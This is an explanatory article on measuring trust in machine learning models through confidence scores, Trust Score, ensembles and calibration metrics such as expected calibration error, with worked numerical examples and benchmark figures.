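# Distributional and confidence-based measures of trust in machine learning models

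## The basic terms of confidence, trust and reliance

A machine learning model is a program that learns from examples how to turn an input into an answer. Many models also return a confidence with each answer, which is a number from 0 to 1 that stands for the chance that the answer is right. People use confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to check, and automated systems use it to decide when to act and when to ask a person. How much they should rely on it depends on how the model produces it and how well it matches the record of right and wrong answers. Researchers have developed further measures of trust based on confidence. Some summarise a model in a single score, while others use a distribution, which keeps information that is lost in a single score.

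### What models output

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter has two classes, spam and legitimate mail, while a model that identifies animals in photographs may have a thousand. Most modern classifiers are probabilistic, which means they return a probability for every class, and these probabilities add up to 1. Given a photograph, the animal classifier might return 0.7 for fox, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for cat. Its answer is normally the class with the highest probability, here fox, and its confidence is normally that probability, 0.7.

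A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, has no fixed list of answers. It handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it returns a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its *T* tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

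$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 therefore has probability 0.72. This is the probability of those exact words, not the probability that the answer is correct. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are equally correct, but the probability is split between them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists two other signals of confidence: what the model writes when asked how sure it is, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. One signal can track correctness well while another from the same model tracks it badly, and most users see only the text.

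### Why overall accuracy does not settle which answers to act on

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are right. It doesn't show which answers are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of two models that are each right 90% of the time. The models would tie on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, but their errors may not be equally easy to find. If one model gives every answer the same high confidence, a user with a hundred answers must check all of them to find the ten errors. If the other gives low confidence to only the ten wrong answers, the user needs to check just those ten.

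Calibration, the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right, cannot fully explain the difference, although the two researchers give it as the reason. They also describe a model that always returns a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help the user find the errors. To be useful for choosing among answers, confidence must also differ between right and wrong ones.

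A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same while its results on individual questions change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested language models on reworded versions of test questions. Accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points, and by 7.3 at most, but results on individual questions were far less stable. Even where a majority vote over the rewordings gave exactly the original accuracy, up to 23% of the individual results had changed, with gains on some questions cancelling losses on others. Stronger models were more stable on mathematics problems, but the changes stayed large on two sets of factual questions. A user who asks a question once, in one wording, cannot tell from the accuracy figure that the result may depend on the wording.

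Sorting answers by topic and confidence helps, but errors can still cancel out within each group. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, point out that answers on one topic and at one confidence level can have opposite errors, depending on features of the reasoning that the model wrote out beforehand. For example, a model might give 100 medical answers, all with confidence 0.8. If the 50 with long reasoning are right 90% of the time and the 50 with short reasoning are right 70% of the time, the average accuracy is 80%. This matches the confidence, even though 0.8 is too low for the answers with long reasoning and too high for the rest.

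### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In their 2004 *Human Factors* review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat both as failures of reliance and ask what part trust plays in them.

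Before Lee and See, some writers had defined trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and others as the state of being at risk. To sort out these definitions, Lee and See borrowed a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because other factors also affect what a person does. For example, an operator may trust a controller completely but have no time to switch it on.

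Definitions of reliance vary as well. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) defines it as any human decision or action that takes an AI's recommendation into account. A narrower definition, acting on a model's answer without checking it, suits the study of confidence better because confidence scores are meant to help people decide when they can skip the checking. Under this definition, someone who reads an answer and then looks it up elsewhere has considered the answer but has not relied on it.

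Trust is a person's attitude toward a model, while trustworthiness is a property of the model itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction for trust between people. People may distrust a reliable model, or trust an unreliable one because its prose is fluent. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust "warranted" when trustworthiness causes it. By that definition, a patient who trusts a medical model for its confident tone has unwarranted trust even if the model is excellent. Both trust and trustworthiness also depend on the task, as *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) stresses. A person can sensibly trust a model to translate a letter but not to add up an invoice, so a trust score means little without the kind of question it covers.

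Philosophers disagree about whether "trust" is the right word for machines. Annette Baier used "reliance" for trust in inanimate objects, such as a stool that should hold one's weight, so in her usage the word describes something closer to an attitude than to a behaviour. Nobody feels betrayed if the stool breaks, because nobody credited it with intentions. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* keeps the word "trust" for AI because people do credit AI with intentions. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) is more doubtful, noting that it remains unclear what trusting an AI adds to relying on it and that some critics regard talk of "trustworthy AI" as marketing. Most confidence-based measures don't depend on settling this question, because they treat trust as an estimate of how likely a model is to be right, which doesn't require the model to have intentions.

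The gap between attitude and behaviour matters more in practice. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students expressed more trust in human experts than in AI systems but consulted AI systems more often. One reason was convenience, as there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Interviews like these are better for explaining how this gap arises than for showing how common it is.

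Survey figures from working programmers show the same pattern. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked in its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) how far people trusted the output of AI tools at work. Of 14,304 respondents, 48% trusted it when they could easily verify it, 12% did not trust it for most tasks, and only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. Yet 73% of those who used AI coding assistants or agents used them every day, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Daily use does not imply reliance in the narrow sense, since a programmer who runs an assistant all day but tests every line of its code hardly relies on it. A survey question about trust does not measure how many programmers test every line.

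That limit applies to questionnaires in general. People may say they trust a system and then act as if they did not, so researchers who only ask about trust can draw false conclusions about reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) describes this risk in studies of explainable AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such questionnaires, covers a three-question trust scale that predicted people's intention to rely on a system, but in Ajzen and Fishbein's sequence an intention comes one step before the behaviour.

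To judge whether people rely on a system appropriately, a researcher has to know both whether they followed each piece of advice and whether that advice was correct. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person who accepts every suggestion from an accurate system will perform well without distinguishing good suggestions from bad ones.

### Three meanings of "distribution"

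A distribution describes how a total is spread over a range of possibilities. Work on trust uses the word for three things, and weather forecasting has everyday examples of all three. The comparison is fair because, as *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2021) observes, forecasts are often wrong but people still find them useful.

A distribution can cover the possible answers to a single question. For example, a weather forecast might give tomorrow a 0.7 probability of rain, 0.2 of cloud and 0.1 of sun. A classifier's class probabilities are a distribution of this kind.

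**Over many answers.** At the end of the year, someone scores all 365 forecasts by how well each turned out and plots the scores. Most scores are high, but there is a cluster of low ones from the spring, which the average would not show. This distribution covers many questions whose answers are already known, and it shows how performance varies from one to the next. A trust density is a plot of this kind for a machine learning model.

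A second-order distribution gives a probability to each possible value of an unknown probability, such as a forecaster's long-run success rate. One forecaster has been right on four days out of five, and another on 400 days out of 500. The best guess at the success rate is 0.8 for both, but five days are weak evidence. A forecaster with a true rate of only 0.5 would be right on at least four days out of five with probability 6/32, or nearly one time in five. After 500 days, the second forecaster's true rate almost certainly lies within a few percentage points of 0.8. The second-order distribution is therefore wider for the first forecaster, because a larger range of rates remains plausible.

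*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) also treats reliability as an unknown quantity, in this case for groups of language models that answer the same questions. Its method assumes that every question has an unknown true answer and that every model has an unmeasured reliability. It then infers the reliabilities from the pattern of agreement among the models.

More data affect these distributions differently. After ten years of forecasts, almost no uncertainty remains about a forecaster's long-run rate, provided her skill stays the same. The plot of her scores becomes more detailed but not necessarily narrower, because if spring weather is hard to predict, the cluster of bad scores remains. Tomorrow's chance of rain may still be 0.7, however long her record is.

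### An example with ten answers

A small set of results is enough to work through most measures of confidence and trust by hand. In this example, a model answers ten questions of one kind and assigns a confidence of 0.9 to five answers and 0.6 to the other five.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The model's accuracy is 7/10, or 0.7.

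Someone looking at these results might want to know whether one particular answer is right, such as one of the five at 0.6. Someone choosing a model for a job might instead want to know how good this one is on questions of this kind. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper on explaining the output of classifiers, distinguishes these as trusting a prediction and trusting a model. A measure of trust may also address how certain the estimate of the model's quality is. Seven right answers out of ten and 700 out of 1,000 give the same accuracy, but the ten answers are much weaker evidence for it.

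## How a classifier's confidence score is computed

The usual confidence score is the probability of the top class. It requires no extra computation, because the classifier already computes class probabilities. Other scores come from averaging several networks, comparing the new input with the training examples, or training a second model to detect the first one's errors. These take more computation, and on recent image classifiers several of them detect errors no better than the top class probability does.

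### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a neural network gives each class a raw score, also called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the animal classifier gives a photograph raw scores of 2 for fox, 1 for dog and 0 for cat. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the differences between raw scores matter, so 12, 11 and 10 would give the same result. A language model applies the same function to the raw scores of its possible next tokens.

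The top probability here is 0.665. The margin is the gap between the two leading classes, which is 0.420 in probabilities. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measure it in raw scores instead, where it is 1. Entropy takes all the classes into account:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when every class has an equal share. The photograph's entropy is 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Low entropy goes with high confidence, but entropy and the margin are only meant to rank answers, not to give the chance that an answer is right.

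With three or more classes, top probability, margin and entropy can rank predictions differently. For example, the predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same top probability. The second is more confident by margin, the gap between the top two probabilities (0.25 versus 0), but less confident by entropy, which is higher when probability is more spread out (1.04 versus 0.69 nats).

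The choice of confidence score often matters little on real classifiers. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained one network to 92.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The paper compared scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5. The top probability reached 0.9230 and entropy reached 0.9233.

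Some more elaborate scores are the top probability in another form. Das, Dasgupta and Dutta (2025), in *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification*, treat the class probabilities as a point in a curved space and measure its distance from complete certainty. Their reliability score is

$$R = \exp\left(-2\lambda \arccos\sqrt{p_{\max}}\right)$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the top probability after a correction step and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. In a test on virus particles used in gene therapy, setting aside the 34.5% of samples with low scores cut the error rate among the rest from 16.8% to 6.9%. But $R$ rises whenever $p_{\max}$ rises, so a suitable cut-off on $p_{\max}$ would have set aside exactly the same samples.

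### Near-certainty far from the training data

Softmax divides all the probability among the classes the network was trained on. If those classes are fox, dog and cat, a photograph of a boat still has its probability split among those three, and the split can be uneven. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a common type of network, confidence is almost always high on inputs far from anything in the training data.

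These networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input multiplied by ever larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves, as *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains. There, the gaps between raw scores normally keep growing. If the photograph's scores of 2, 1 and 0 grew to 20, 10 and 0, the top probability would rise from 0.665 to 0.99995, even though the input would be no more like a fox.

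Pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits this effect on images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence therefore cannot come arbitrarily close to 1, though infinitely many inputs still receive high confidence. Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by training networks to give low confidence far from the training data, with little change in test error. The 2023 paper instead adds an extra class and shifts probability to it as inputs move away from the training data.

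### Averaging several networks or several passes

Two networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights if they start from different random ones. They tend to agree on easy inputs and may differ on hard ones. A deep ensemble, the method of *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), uses this by averaging the class probabilities of $M$ separately trained networks and taking the highest average as the confidence:

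$$c = \max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

If one network gives fox 0.9 and another gives dog 0.9, the average for each class is 0.5, so disagreement lowers the confidence.

Monte Carlo dropout produces varied predictions from a single network. Dropout sets randomly chosen internal values to zero during training, and engineers normally switch it off afterwards. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes leaving it on, running the same input through the network many times, and averaging the results with the same formula, where $M$ is now the number of passes.

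An average can hide how much the networks disagree. Suppose there are two classes, and three networks all give fox a probability of 0.7, while three others give it 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The confidence is 0.7 in both cases. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) splits the entropy of the averaged probabilities into the average entropy of the individual networks and a remainder that measures disagreement. For the second trio, the total entropy is 0.61, the average entropy is 0.42 and the remainder is 0.19. For the first trio, the remainder is zero. Researchers interpret this remainder as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

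Ensembles and dropout both add computing time. In Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, training one network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took about 3 hours, while ensemble methods took about 25. Each photograph must then pass through all ten networks of the ensemble. Dropout needs only one trained network, but the benchmark used 100 passes through it for every answer.

Agreement between networks is weak evidence that they are right when they share the cause of a mistake. If the people who labelled the training photographs called every wolf a dog, ten networks trained on those labels will probably all classify a new wolf as a dog, and averaging their predictions won't lower the confidence. In a more extreme case, a sub-ensemble saves time by training ten final layers on top of one shared body, so all ten receive the same internal description of the image. In the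 benchmark, Hofman and colleagues used disagreement to tell CIFAR-10 images from images of unfamiliar kinds. Ten separate networks reached an AUROC of 0.90 on unfamiliar images that resembled CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on less similar ones. The sub-ensemble scored 0.50 on both, no better than guessing.

Another way to look for agreement is to change the input. Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes to each image, such as a slight rotation or blur, and combined how often the answer stayed the same and how far the confidence moved into one score. On unaltered test data, this score's AUROC for finding errors was 0.057 below that of the top probability for one large group of networks, and the score took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Their explanation is that an answer can flip only if the margin is small compared with the movement in the raw scores, and the margin is already known from the first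 pass. Among images with similar margins, the size of the movement predicted errors at an AUROC of only 0.515.

The extra passes did help with images altered to fool the network. The consistency score separated altered images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. The top probability had an AUROC of 0.37, worse than guessing, because the altered images tended to get higher confidence than the clean ones.

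### The Trust Score

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed a check that does not use the classifier's own confidence. The check, called Trust Score, compares the new input with the training examples of each class and measures whether the predicted class is the nearest one. It needs the classifier's prediction but no access to the classifier's inner workings.

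First, the method removes outliers. For each training example it finds the radius of the smallest circle, or its equivalent in more dimensions, that contains $k$ examples of the same class. A large radius means that the example has few neighbours. The method drops up to a share $\alpha$ of each class, starting with the most isolated examples. If $\hat{H}_\ell$ is what remains of class $\ell$, $h(x)$ is the predicted class for input $x$, and $d$ is the distance to the nearest remaining example, the Trust Score is

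$$\xi(x) = \frac{\min_{\ell \neq h(x)} d(x, \hat{H}_\ell)}{d(x, \hat{H}_{h(x)})}$$

A score above 1 means the predicted class is nearer than any other. The score has no upper limit, so it is not a confidence between 0 and 1.

Suppose two measurements describe each animal. The training foxes are at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (5, 1), and the dogs are at (6, 0), (7, 0), (6, 1), (7, 1) and (9, 4). With $\alpha = 0.2$, the method can drop one example from each class. With $k = 2$, the radius is the distance to the nearest other member of the class, because the example itself counts as the first neighbor. The radius is 4 for the fox at (5, 1), about 3.6 for the dog at (9, 4), and 1 for all the others, so the method drops those two.

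The classifier labels a new animal at (4, 1) a fox. The nearest remaining dog is 2 away and the nearest remaining fox is 3 away, so the Trust Score is 2/3, which suggests the label may be wrong. If the first step had not removed the stray fox at (5, 1), the nearest fox would have been 1 away. The score would then have been 2, and the label would have looked reliable because of one outlier.

Jiang and colleagues tested the score on five public datasets of low or medium dimension, with three types of classifier for each. It identified both right and wrong answers more precisely than the classifiers' own confidence did, but the advantage shrank as classifiers became more accurate. On three sets of small images, including CIFAR-10, the score gave little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues call the result on a fourth, CIFAR-100, essentially negative. They also proved that, under assumptions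 about the data, a high enough score means that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier. This doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, because even the best possible classifier can err. If foxes and dogs overlap so much in some region of the data that the best classifier gets 30% of the animals there wrong, a classifier with high scores in that region can also be wrong 30% of the time.

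The classifier needs no retraining, but the system has to keep the training examples and search them for each new input. For the larger image sets, Jiang and colleagues skipped the outlier step and compressed the network's internal features to 20 numbers per image.

In high dimensions, distances can become too similar to be informative. The squared distance between two random points in a square has a standard deviation equal to 84% of its average. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and in a cube with that many dimensions the standard deviation is only about 2% of the average. The nearest and farthest points are then almost equally far away, which pushes a ratio of distances towards 1. Real images are far from random points, and the theory of Jiang and colleagues allows for data that vary in only a few independent ways. Even so, distances between a network's internal features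 have performed unevenly on large image sets.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested 20 scores on networks trained on ImageNet, using 77 sets of corrupted or unusual images. The table gives the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones on three of the networks. The nearest-neighbour score measures distance to the training examples regardless of their class.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
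|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust Score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Shin and Kim's combined score | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Shin and Kim argue that training already puts most information about the distances between classes into the top probability. Their score therefore discards the main directions in which features vary, measures distance within the predicted class along the remaining directions, and combines the result with the top probability. This gives a small improvement. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022), an earlier successor to the Trust Score, also combined information about neighbouring points with the classifier's output.

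Distance may be better suited to spotting unfamiliar inputs than to predicting which answers are correct. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), a distance score did well at the first task and poorly at the second.

### A second model that predicts errors

One can train a second model to tell right answers from wrong ones, using known examples of each, instead of choosing a formula. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) describes versions that take the classifier's raw scores or its internal features as input. One of them, ConfidNet, is a small network attached to the features just before the final layer.

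Gogulapati used logistic regression, one of the simplest choices. With the top probability $q$ and the entropy $H$ each expressed as a number of standard deviations above its average, the fitted chance of an error is

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-2.977 + 0.836\,q + 1.804\,H)}}$$

An image with average top probability and entropy gets an error chance of about 0.05. The chance rises to 0.26 if the top probability is two standard deviations below average and the entropy is two above. The two signals carry nearly the same information, so neither weight means much on its own. The positive weight on $q$ therefore does not show that higher confidence leads to more errors.

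A model like this needs very little compute, but it can need a lot of labelled data. A network usually makes few mistakes on the examples it trained on, so the second model needs new ones, and an accurate classifier makes few mistakes on those too. Of the 1,000 images Gogulapati used for fitting, the classifier got only 76 wrong.

A second model can find errors that a classifier's confidence score misses. *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.923 to 0.926 for such models on two sets of computer network traffic, compared with 0.895 and 0.911 for the classifier's own confidence. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) studies a model that is not a classifier but reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. Among pairs of photographs with similar confidence, that model's own score was close to chance at identifying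 failures, while a second model trained on the first model's internal features still found many.

Giving the second model more information can make it worse. When Gogulapati added the distance from each image to the centre of its predicted class, the AUROC fell from 0.9235 to 0.8814. Of the 5,000 test images the new model rated safest, 34 were misclassified, compared with 8 when images were ranked by entropy alone. This may be because logistic regression is fitted to produce accurate probabilities rather than the best ranking, so noise in the distances could have reordered the many images with almost equal confidence. The study tested one network from one training run, using a simple distance measure.

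A second model also depends on the kinds of errors in its training data. Kalita and Singh found that their consistency signals helped on images with added noise, but not on images with kinds of corruption absent from training.

### Ensembles and dropout on the same data

The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues compares 23 methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with three runs for each. In one test, the researchers discard the most uncertain answers first, measure the accuracy of the rest, and average that accuracy over every share discarded, from none to nearly all. Another test uses AUROC to measure how well uncertainty separates familiar images from very different ones. Higher scores are better in both tests.

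| Method | ImageNet: accuracy after discarding | ImageNet: unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10: accuracy after discarding | CIFAR-10: unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.927 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.912 |
| Dropout, 100 passes | 0.921 | 0.780 | 0.990 | 0.894 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 0.935 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.928 |
| Sub-ensemble of 10 final layers | 0.902 | 0.733 | 0.994 | 0.498 |

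The ensemble beats a single network by less than one percentage point when confidence is used to choose which answers to keep, and it takes roughly eight times as much training. Part of that lead may come from the ensemble usually getting more answers right, which raises the average accuracy even if its confidence scores rank the answers no better. The ensemble's advantage is larger on unfamiliar ImageNet images, while dropout hardly differs from a single network there. Two methods that return a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities did worse than the single network on all four measures.

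The method may also work better than the results with the ImageNet ensemble suggest. The ensemble's ten networks started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the randomness of further training, so they are more alike than networks trained from scratch.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) benchmarked scores across two types of network and four image collections and found a similar difference between the two tasks. Simple scores based on class probabilities were best at finding wrong answers. For unfamiliar images, the best score depended on the type of network and on how far the images were from the training data.

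## What calibration means and how it is measured

The benchmark tests of Hofman and colleagues depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would leave the results unchanged. But someone who reads a confidence of 0.9 as a nine-in-ten chance needs the number itself to be accurate. A model is calibrated if, for every confidence $c$ that it uses,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

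The statistician Philip Dawid described the same condition for forecasters in 1982: about 30% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 30% probability should happen. The condition applies to groups of answers, because a single answer with confidence 0.9 can be right or wrong without showing that 0.9 was the wrong number.

### Calibration with many classes

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) distinguish several versions of calibration in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. Calibration can cover all of a classifier's class probabilities or only the highest, which is the probability of the answer the model gives. The second kind is called top-answer calibration. If an image classifier has it, 70% of the answers should be right among photographs where the highest probability is 0.7.

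Per-class calibration also covers classes other than the model's top prediction. Of the photographs that the model gives a 0.1 probability of showing a cat, 10% should show cats. Kumar and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, its top prediction, and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. A doctor deciding on further tests also needs the 10% to be accurate.

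A model can pass the top-answer test and fail the per-class one. If it labels 100 photographs "fox" and 100 "dog", all with confidence 0.8, and 90 of the fox labels and 70 of the dog labels are correct, the opposite errors for the two classes cancel out in the top-answer test.

Full-distribution calibration is the strictest version. Among all photographs to which a model assigns probabilities of exactly 0.7 for fox, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for cat, the three animals must occur in those proportions. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) points out that this is harder to check because the condition involves a whole list of numbers. To check one probability, a researcher might sort answers into ten ranges. Using ten ranges for each of two probabilities (the third follows from them) produces 55 possible combinations, and a model with 1,000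 classes produces far too many to fill with data. Most published calibration figures therefore cover only the top answer.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The researcher sorts the answers into bins, which are ranges of confidence such as 0.8 to 0.9, and draws one point per bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. Weather forecasters used tables of this kind long before machine learning researchers did, and *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces them to Cleve Hallenbeck's 1920 work on rain forecasts.

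The ten-answer example gives two points. At confidence 0.6, the accuracy is 3/5, so the point is on the diagonal. At confidence 0.9, the accuracy is 4/5, so the point is below the diagonal.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the diagram into one number. It is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

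Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. For the ten answers,

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.8 - 0.9| + \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.6 - 0.6| = 0.05$$

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Here the whole 0.05 comes from overconfidence, but a model that was underconfident by the same amount would have the same ECE.

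ECE needs only a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, which most benchmarks already provide. Developers still seldom publish ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports of nine recent language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### How bins and small samples distort ECE

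The model in the example uses only two confidence values, so the bins are obvious. Most classifiers return a slightly different confidence for almost every answer, so the researcher has to choose the bins. The choice affects the result because overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out.

If four of the five answers at 0.6 had been right instead of three, the model would be overconfident by 0.1 at 0.9 and underconfident by 0.2 at 0.6. With two bins, the ECE would be 0.15. With a single bin, the accuracy would be 0.8 and the average confidence 0.75, so the ECE would be only 0.05.

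Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. They also proved that for any choice of bins, there are data for which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. They saw the effect in practice with a network tested on 25,000 ImageNet photographs, where the measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

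However, finer bins hold fewer answers, so chance alone produces gaps, which can be large, as the ten-answer example shows. The five answers in the upper bin can have an accuracy of 0.8 or 1, but never 0.9, so the bin's gap is at least 0.1 and the ECE is at least 0.05. The model's measured ECE of 0.05 is therefore the lowest it could have had on these ten answers. If the model were perfectly calibrated, with true chances of exactly 0.9 and 0.6, its ECE on ten answers would average 0.14, so the measured 0.05 is not evidence of miscalibration.

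Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give an exact formula for this bias in one case. They use the squared version of ECE, which averages the squares of the gaps. For a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with $K$ bins of equal width and $n$ answers, the expected result is

$$\frac{K}{6n}\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^{n}\right)$$

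when it should be zero. The number of bins appears because a bin with few answers has a small weight but a noisy accuracy, and these two effects cancel. Every bin that contains any answers therefore adds about the same amount of error, so doubling the number of bins roughly doubles the bias. With 15 bins and 100 answers, the formula gives 0.025, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.16. With 10,000 answers the typical gap falls to about 0.016.

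In simulations for *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the bias was largest when the model was perfectly calibrated and generally shrank as the true calibration error grew. Even with 5,000 answers, the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model could be off by 0.02. A reported improvement from 0.03 to 0.02 may therefore be within the method's error, particularly if the two figures were computed with different numbers of answers or bins.

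*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that an estimate of ECE must allow for both cancellation within bins and noise in each bin's average. Chatterjee and Barber cite a proposed compromise in which the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of answers, so a thousand times as much data would justify ten times as many bins.

Collecting more data helps if accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proves that under this assumption ECE approaches the true error as the numbers of answers and bins grow. Without such an assumption, no method is guaranteed to be accurate. Chatterjee and Barber adapt an earlier result to show that, if a model's confidence can take any value in some range around 0.5, every method of estimating squared ECE has an average error of at least 0.125 on some set of data, however many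 answers the researcher collects. This is because accuracy could jump up and down between confidence values too close together for any sample to reveal the jumps.

### Estimators without bins

Small changes in confidence can change ECE a lot. Błasiok and Nakkiran shifted each prediction in a nearly calibrated set by at most 0.05, raising the predictions for events that happened and lowering the others. This raised the 20-bin ECE from 0.06 to 0.31.

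Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.51 to the half of its answers that are right and 0.49 to the half that are wrong. Accuracy is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.49 in both, and so is the ECE. Changing every confidence by 0.01, to 0.5, would reduce the ECE to zero, because half of all the answers are right.

Smooth ECE, the measure that Błasiok and Nakkiran propose, replaces bins with weighted averages. Let $c_i$ be the confidence of answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At each point $t$ on the confidence scale, the method averages the differences $y_i - c_i$, giving more weight to answers with confidence near $t$:

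$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)\right| dt$$

The weight $K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, adjusted at the ends of the scale. A wider curve smooths more and gives a lower result. The method uses the one width that equals the resulting smooth ECE, so the user doesn't have to set it. On the ten answers, smooth ECE is 0.05, the same as ordinary ECE, because the only gap, at 0.9, has no opposite gap to cancel it. For the model with confidences of 0.49 and 0.51, smooth ECE is about 0.06, while ordinary ECE is 0.49.

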